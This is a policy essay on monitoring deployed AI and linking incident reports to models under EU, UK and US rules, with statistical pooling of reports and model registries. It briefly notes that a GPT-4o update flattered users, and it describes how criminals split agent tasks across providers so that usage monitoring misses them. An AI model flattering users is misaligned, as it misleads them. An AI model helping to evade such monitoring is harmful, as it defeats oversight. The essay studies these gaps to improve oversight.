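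*Article 73* covers high-risk systems, so it may not apply to a general chatbot. If somebody dies after following ChatGPT's medical advice, that use alone does not make the chatbot high-risk. OpenAI might still have to report the death to the AI Office under the separate duty for developers of the most capable models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for a company to stay silent, though a victim's lawyer could still find the report useful.

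California's law on frontier developers applies only to very severe incidents, but from 2027 the state's emergency services office will publish yearly anonymised totals, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Under a separate Californian law, SB 243, operators of companion chatbots must tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean that more users were in crisis or that the chatbots had become better at recognising a crisis.

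### What incident databases hold, and what they miss

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database. Its editors link each case to news reports and record who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find AI incidents in the news for its own monitor. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

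Those numbers depend partly on what journalists find interesting. A fatal crash or a faked video of a politician will probably appear in the databases, but a false sentence in a Newcastle resident's care notes will appear only if somebody writes about it. The databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows the total number of uses or how many cases went unreported. Pratt and Tanjaya found little coordinated infrastructure for reporting incidents and little sign that companies share summaries of what their own monitoring finds.

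Medicine has better measurements of under-reporting. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of adverse drug reactions in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% went unreported. US health inspectors found in 2012 that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed patients. If AI incidents went unreported as often as drug reactions, each report would represent about 17 cases. The true number could well be higher, because most people who use AI have no one in a doctor's role to notice the harm.

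Companies may file incomplete or late reports even when reporting is compulsory. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian and dragged her, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports. It agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes instead of within a few days. Officials could discover these failures because a crash leaves a damaged car, and often a police report and witnesses, whereas a chatbot's bad advice may be recorded only in the company's logs.

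### Models that anyone can run

If the hackers that Anthropic caught had run an open-weight model on their own servers, no hosting company could have noticed them. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anybody tracks how people use open models, though some of that use passes through companies that can count it.

Websites where developers share models, such as Hugging Face, can count downloads. Researchers found in 2025 that models from Chinese developers had made up about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the previous year, slightly more than American models. But download counts are a poor measure of use, because a single download may be an automated test or may supply a product with a million customers. Hugging Face also lets people who upload a modified model name the original, which can reveal families of related models if they do so honestly. Modified models that companies keep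 private, as Cursor does, don't appear there.

Hosts can see how models are used, at least when customers rent a running model and not just bare machines. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many hosts, published a study of its traffic in December 2025. Open-weight models handled about a third of that traffic by late 2025, and role-play made up roughly half of those models' use. OpenRouter's customers include many programmers and hobbyists, so banks and hospitals probably use open models differently. An authority could learn about a wider range of users by asking the largest hosts to each report the same monthly totals for every open-weight model. It would still miss people who run models at home or on a company's private servers, and would need surveys to estimate how many there are.

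### Agents that use several services

An agent can spread one task across several companies. Suppose a criminal's agent asks one company's model to find out who pays a firm's bills, asks a second company's model to write a polite invoice, and sends the result through an email service. Each company sees a request that an honest business might make. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio could miss harm divided across requests to different models. In 2025, Anthropic could piece together the hackers' small tasks partly because the hackers had used Claude for so many of them.

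Agents make the number of requests a poor measure of activity. A person might ask a chatbot ten questions in an afternoon, whereas an agent can make thousands of calls to a model while completing one job. If a host reports that traffic from banks has risen tenfold, officials cannot tell whether ten times as many bankers use the model or the same bankers have started using agents. They would need separate counts of users, tasks and calls. For agents, they would also want to know what the software could do without approval, such as send money.

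Companies could give each agent an identifier and include it in the agent's requests, so that investigators could link records from different services after an incident. This would help investigate mistakes by honest companies, but a criminal running his own agent would remove the identifier. If every service recorded the identifier, the companies together would also hold a detailed history of what each agent's owner had done.

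### What NTIA proposed for open models

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, considered whether the government should restrict open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the government collect evidence about these models, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act if a model's added risks substantially outweighed its benefits.

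For each risk, officials would keep a list of warning signs and possible responses. A sign could be technical, such as an agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how widely people had adopted a system. NTIA also wanted the government to test the best closed models, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". A government has to use this period to prepare, because nobody can take back weights once they are released.

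Governments may have little time to study how a closed model is used before a comparable open-weight model is released. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. A survey every two weeks could produce several sets of results in that time, but a yearly summary of incidents might arrive after the open-weight model had been released.

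NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Its report had come out of the Biden executive order that President Trump later revoked, and the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models in its AI plan of July 2025. Some evidence-gathering continued. In September 2025 the US testing centre CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The report combined a test of ability with a measure of adoption, as NTIA had wanted, but officials cannot tell from a single comparison at what point they should act.

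### What would show that monitoring of use works

Officials could test a host's filters with cases whose answers they already know. With the company's agreement or under a legal order, they could add 1,000 invented conversations about fraud to its traffic without telling the staff who review warnings. If the filters caught 700 of these, or 70%, and also flagged 350 real cases, officials could estimate that there were about 500 real cases in total. The true number would probably be higher, because real criminals are likely to hide their intentions better than officials posing as them. Repeating the test each year would show whether the filters were getting worse.

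Surveys need a similar check. Researchers could ask several thousand people what they had used chatbots for in the past month and, with their consent, compare the answers with their chat logs. If people consistently reported only half of their health questions, for instance, researchers could correct for this in later surveys. They could then more confidently estimate the use of open-weight models, for which no company holds the logs.

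Even accurate figures are worth collecting only if they reveal problems in time for someone to act. An authority could record when its monitoring detected each serious problem and when the public learned of it from a newspaper, a lawsuit or a researcher. If these sources were still usually first after two years, the authority would do better to spend the money on investigators and a complaints office.

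## Can the two stages be linked?

A health regulator may receive reports of errors in AI-written notes without learning which model wrote them, and the officials who question that model's developer may never see the reports. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed linking the two through a central body with direct ties to the developers of foundation models. Sector regulators would report problems with products built on these models to the central body. Its staff would look for problems common to several sectors, send the developer one set of questions, and pass the answers back to the regulators.

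Health inspectors would still judge whether an omission in a patient's notes was dangerous, and the central staff would add their knowledge of which products shared a model. The developer's answer would also reach regulators whose sectors had not yet had problems. If the developer confirmed that an update sometimes dropped the word "not" from summaries, the insurance regulator could warn insurers before anyone wrongly lost a claim.

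Warnings could also start with the developer. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model sometimes misreads decimal points. It may not know which customers this endangers, but the central body could alert the medicines regulator the same day. A central body would also save effort by reducing the number of relationships to maintain. If eight regulators each dealt directly with five developers, there would be 40 relationships. With a central body there would be 13, eight with regulators and five with developers.

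### What Britain has built since 2023

The British government already had a similar plan. Its March 2023 white paper on AI proposed central teams to watch for new developments and assess risks across sectors, but the first versions were not due for more than a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute urged ministers not to wait and suggested starting with a national collection of AI failures, including unpublicized ones that companies had reported to a regulator.

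Britain has since concentrated on the part that deals with developers. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the AI Security Institute had over a hundred technical experts. But the institute still relies on voluntary cooperation. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that this guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate amid growing demands for regulation. Developers might show the institute less if it passed everything it learned to regulators that could fine them.

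The regulators that oversee AI products are only loosely connected. Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) describes the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group that started in 2020. Its four members regulate competition, finance, data protection and communications. The forum would probably hear about a false care note in Newcastle only if somebody complained to the data protection regulator.

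In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, ministers Kendall and Kyle also asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year. These reports could show which regulators are working on AI, but they are not a shared record of failures. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* notes that foundation models remain a challenge for sector regulators because they span all sectors.

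In July 2026 the government abolished its science and technology department. AI policy and dealings with the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and online safety moved to the culture ministry, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The officials who work most closely with AI developers are now nearer to the prime minister, but in a different department from those who handle online harm.

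Britain may soon collect more AI incident reports. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised in October to consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, partly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government proposed an amendment on 19 October, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

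The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill concerns cybersecurity and essential services, so it probably won't help anyone trace a false sentence in a care note. Britain has officials who know the models and regulators who know the products, but no office has the job of connecting them.

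### What pooled reports can reveal

A central body could notice faults that produce too few reports for any one regulator to notice. Suppose companies in eight sectors use the same model, and each sector's regulator receives an average of 2.5 reports a month of false statements in the model's output. After an update, each receives four.

If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ reports a month, the chance of receiving k or more is:

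1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

For one regulator, λ is 2.5 and k is 4:

1 − 0.0821 × (1 + 2.5 + 3.125 + 2.604) ≈ 24%

A regulator would therefore see four or more reports in about three months of every year even if nothing had changed, so it would have little reason to investigate. Together, the eight regulators have 32 reports when they would expect 20. If nothing had changed, they would receive 32 or more in only about 0.8% of months, or roughly one month in ten years.

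Pooling reports works because the excess from a real fault grows faster than chance variation. With eight regulators instead of one, the excess grows eightfold, from 1.5 reports to 12, while typical random variation grows only by a factor of the square root of eight, from about 1.6 reports to 4.5.

But the calculation depends on good records. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens when some reports don't name the model or when people use it more than the central body realises.

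| Situation | Reports | Expected | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report names the model | 32 | 20 | 0.8% |
| Half of the reports name it | 16 | 10 | 5% |
| A quarter of the reports name it | 8 | 5 | 13% |
| Every report names it, but use has grown by a quarter | 32 | 25 | 10% |
| Every report names it, but use has grown by 60% | 32 | 32 | 52% |

In the last case, the whole increase comes from people using the model more. The central body would need hosts' figures for each sector, as well as incident reports, to find this out.

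The reports must also be independent. If people report each incident to two regulators, 32 reports describe only 16 incidents, and the evidence is as weak as if half the reports had left out the model's name. A newspaper story could also prompt people in all eight sectors to report old problems in the same week. Asking when each failure happened, as well as when it was reported, would help officials recognise this.

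A body that checked 100 faultless models every month at the 0.8% level would still get about ten false alarms a year. It should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask the developer a question, not as proof of a fault.

Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one sector. Suppose the health regulator receives eight reports where it expects 2.5, which would happen by chance 0.4% of the time. The other seven regulators receive 17 between them, about the usual number. The pooled total is then 25 against an expected 20, which would happen by chance about 16% of the time. The health regulator would have good reason to investigate but the central body would not, so sector regulators should keep checking their own figures.

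Even a real rise across all eight sectors doesn't prove that the model caused it, because the products may share other software. But companies often switch to a new version of the model on different days. If reports about each product rise soon after that product switches, the new version is a likely cause.

The developer could then test for the specific fault. If the model drops the word "not" from one summary in 100,000, the developer would need to check about 300,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Software could do much of this checking, but nobody is likely to attempt it until they know from the reports what to look for.

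### How to trace a report to a model

To name the model in every report, companies need reliable records of which models they use. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register where developers would have to list the most capable models before the public could use them. It recommends that governments run the register themselves, with little outsourcing, although one co-author, Gillian Hadfield, had earlier proposed with Clark that governments license private regulators.

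An entry would identify the developer and say whether the model is open-source. It would describe the model's size, architecture, training data, training compute and hardware, the security around it, what it does, and any test results. It would also summarise how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would not need a licence, but they would confirm or update each entry twice a year. To enforce registration, governments would fine developers a share of their turnover and require companies that use these models to check that they are registered.

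This last rule could help most to link the two stages. If the register recorded which company had checked which model, officials could look up the products built on a given model. Without that record, they would know a great deal about the model but not who depended on it.

McKernon and colleagues compare their register with existing ones for food, drugs, chemicals and nuclear material. The EU requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The closest parallel is the FDA's system of unique identifiers for medical devices.

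An AI model's entry could soon be out of date, though. An update made the day after a developer reviews its entry might not appear in the register for six months. McKernon and colleagues would also let developers group models into families and maintain full information only on the most capable ones, so a smaller model used in a product might have no up-to-date entry of its own. Because their register is meant for models more capable than those of 2024, it might never include the speech models in a product like Magic Notes.

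Version identifiers would help only if they changed whenever the model did. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later. The name stayed the same throughout, so a report that gave only the name would not have identified the version. A host can also change a model's hidden instructions or filters without changing the model, so a complete identifier would have to cover those.

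When another company fine-tunes the model, officials also need a record of which model the new one was built from. Without that record, an authority with ten complaints about Composer 2 and ten about other products built on Kimi K2.5 might treat the two sets as unrelated. Some companies also merge several models into one, so the result has more than one starting model.

An inspector who had two models' weights could often check whether one came from the other, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. This wouldn't work for distillation, because the smaller model can learn a fault from the larger one's answers without sharing any of its weights. In that case, only the company's own records would show the connection.

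Many products also use several models. If Magic Notes records that a resident takes "fifty" tablets instead of "fifteen", the speech model may have transcribed the number wrongly or the language model may have miscopied it. Since August 2025 ChatGPT has been able to switch between a quick model and one that reasons for longer, so the product's name doesn't identify the model that answered. To link an output to a model, the company running the product would have to record which model handled each step.

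Honest companies could attach an identifier to an AI agent's requests, but this also wouldn't show which model the agent used. The identifier shows that the same agent sent an email and made a payment, but the agent may have used a different model for each. The identifier would need to lead to a list of the models used at every step, including those used by any other agents it delegated work to.

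These details are useful only if the companies keep them. Once Beam and the hosts have deleted their copies of a conversation, an investigator may be unable to show which version wrote a disputed note. The companies could solve this without keeping private conversations for longer, by saving one line with the date, the model version and a request number that appears in both companies' logs. The council could store the same number with the note. The investigator still couldn't check the note against the recording, but she could identify the model and compare the note with others it wrote.

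### How the EU connects products with models

The EU has gone furthest in putting models and products under the same officials. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* (consolidated text of 27 July 2026), the AI Office has sole charge of most products whose maker also developed the model, and it supervises those from other companies in the developer's group. The table shows how this works in five cases.

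| Product | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that developed the model | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool from another company in the developer's group | AI Office |
| An AI feature in one of the largest online platforms, whoever developed the model | AI Office |
| A medical device from the company that developed the model | National authority |
| A recruitment tool from an unrelated company | National authority |

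For ChatGPT, this is close to the link the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. Officials who receive a complaint about the chatbot work in the same office as those who can ask about its training, so they don't have to persuade another authority that the problem matters. OpenAI also cannot tell them that the information belongs to a different company.

But *Article 75* leaves four groups of products with national authorities even when one company makes both the product and the model. The first is AI related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The others are safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water; systems that the police, border agencies or financial institutions provide under the Act's special supervision rules; and systems for the administration of justice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law, justifies such exceptions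 on the grounds that specialist supervision exists. Defenders of sector regulators make the same argument, but the exceptions mean that faults in hospitals, power grids, banks and courts go to different authorities.

The division also affects organisations that use a product. If an employer unrelated to OpenAI uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants, the AI Office supervises OpenAI, while a national authority supervises the employer. *Article 75* requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office and inform the other national authorities when they have good reason to think that a general-purpose system with a possible high-risk use breaks the law. This provision comes closest to a system for warning everyone about a shared fault, but it requires evidence of a breach of the Act, and an ordinary error may not be a breach.

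Reports of serious incidents may not reach the country where the harm occurred. For high-risk systems under its supervision, the AI Office must forward the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its recruitment tool wrongly rejects applicants in France, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. It could also inform the French authority, which has more reason to look for other victims, but the rule does not require it to.

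A national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a company the office supervises. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the rules it allegedly broke, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting it. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and a developer could replace the model more than once in that time.

This procedure also wouldn't work for the eight regulators in the earlier example. Receiving four reports instead of 2.5 wouldn't give an individual regulator enough reason to suspect anyone. Only the combined reports would be enough, so the pooling has to happen before a formal request. National authorities must already notify the Commission of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and the AI Office could start by comparing those notifications.

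### When the product and the model have different makers

Most of the difficulty arises when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a Dutch authority investigates a recruitment tool in 2028 that ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The tool's maker doesn't have the model developer's tests for bias, because the Act doesn't require developers to hand them over. The authority asks the developer for the tests, and the developer refuses.

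*Article 75* then lets the authority send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which enforces access to the information. Within 30 days, the office must supply any information it considers relevant to deciding whether the tool breaks the law. The July amendment left this provision unchanged.

The law is arguably weakest where officials most need a link. The paragraph applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed most of the rules for those. Even once they apply, a tool that only prepares notes for a social worker might not count as high-risk. The authority must already have begun an investigation and made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The paragraph also does not require the AI Office to share its answer with, say, a Spanish authority investigating another product built on the same model.

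Defenders can reply that the AI Office still supervises the model's developer, no matter who built the product. If it suspects a breach of the rules for models, it can question the developer without waiting for the Dutch authority to finish. This may be enough for a serious fault in one of the most advanced models, but it helps less with an ordinary bias or a rare false sentence, because the developer may have followed every rule that applies to its model.

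Article 25 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing what information and technical help the maker will get. A model appears to count as such a component. The July amendment also added fines for companies that break this duty, but the duty will not apply until the other high-risk rules do. A recruitment company could then ask for bias tests before choosing a model, while it can still go to another supplier. But a small company may have to accept the developer's standard contract.

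Lawmakers could close much of the gap with two changes. They could let authorities ask for information about a model in any product that has caused serious concern, whether or not the product is high-risk under the Act. They could also require the AI Office to send its answer to every authority investigating a product that uses the same model. Governments could start sooner with their own purchases. If Newcastle City Council's published record had to include the version of every model in Magic Notes, Beam would have to find out those versions and keep the record up to date.

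### Complaints from companies that build on a model

A company that builds a product on another developer's model may notice a fault before any authority does. A maker of note-taking software, for example, sees what the model receives and produces, and can compare one version with the next. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July, lets such companies complain to the AI Office about the model's developer.

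The company fills in a form, explains why it qualifies, and describes the alleged breach, with evidence if possible. It can write in any official EU language. The Commission promises to treat the complaint confidentially, but the company has to identify itself to the office. This could discourage a small company that depends on the developer for its only product, because the developer might guess from the details of the case who had complained.

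The complaint must also concern the Act's rules for models, such as those on documentation, copyright or serious incidents. A customer clearly has grounds to complain if the developer never supplied the required technical information. But if an update makes summaries slightly worse, the customer may have useful evidence of a fault without a breach to report.

A hospital or council that only uses the product cannot use this channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts other complaints under the Act, but not complaints about breaches of the rules for models. A council that suspected a developer of breaking those rules would have to either persuade the software company to complain or contact the authorities in some other way. The two forms are better suited to lawyers who already know which article a company has broken than to a social worker who has noticed strange errors.

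The AI Office could add a simpler form for reporting faults. Senders would give the product, the model version, the date and a description of what went wrong, without having to allege a breach. Staff could then count similar reports from different companies. Developers would probably receive some unfair criticism, since many faults come from the product rather than the model, but the office would use the reports only to decide what to ask.

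### Can a central body cope?

A central body can become a bottleneck if it has too few staff. The AI Office is already small for its work on models, and the July amendment gave it new tasks, including responsibility for checking some high-risk products before they go on sale. The amendment requires the office to have adequate resources, but it makes this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure and gives no figure.

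Some national authorities are not ready either. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026), most EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for setting up authorities to oversee high-risk AI. The AI Office cannot compare reports from a country where nobody collects them, even if the office itself is well staffed.

The regulation allows national authorities to investigate in their own countries on the AI Office's behalf, and it allows the Office to appoint outside experts. The Office can also recover the full cost of its work from companies that break the rules. This doesn't pay for the routine comparison of reports, because most reports will not lead to a finding against anyone.

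Comparing reports may need few people if regulators use the same format. At ten minutes each, 1,000 reports a month would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Investigating the alarms would need more and better-paid staff, but a central team could do this once instead of eight regulators each hiring their own experts. Agreeing on the format may be harder. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not settle how far different sectors could standardise their data, since a "serious" error means different things in a hospital and a bank.

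A central database would also attract thieves, because a list of the models that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on would show an attacker which model to study to disrupt all of them. If the database also contained unresolved faults, it might show the attacker how to cause that disruption.

The central body could avoid holding most of this information. To find the fault in the earlier example, it needs only two numbers from each regulator, 16 in all: how many reports the regulator received and how many it expected. Each month, the central body could send the regulators a model's identifier and ask for those counts. The regulators would keep the case files and the names of the hospitals and banks.

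After an alarm, the central staff would need to read some of the cases. They could read them at the regulators' offices and take away only a description of the fault to show the developer. This would be slower than searching one large database, and the delay might do harm if a fault were spreading quickly. But it would be more secure, because thieves would have to break into eight regulators to get the data that a single database would hold.
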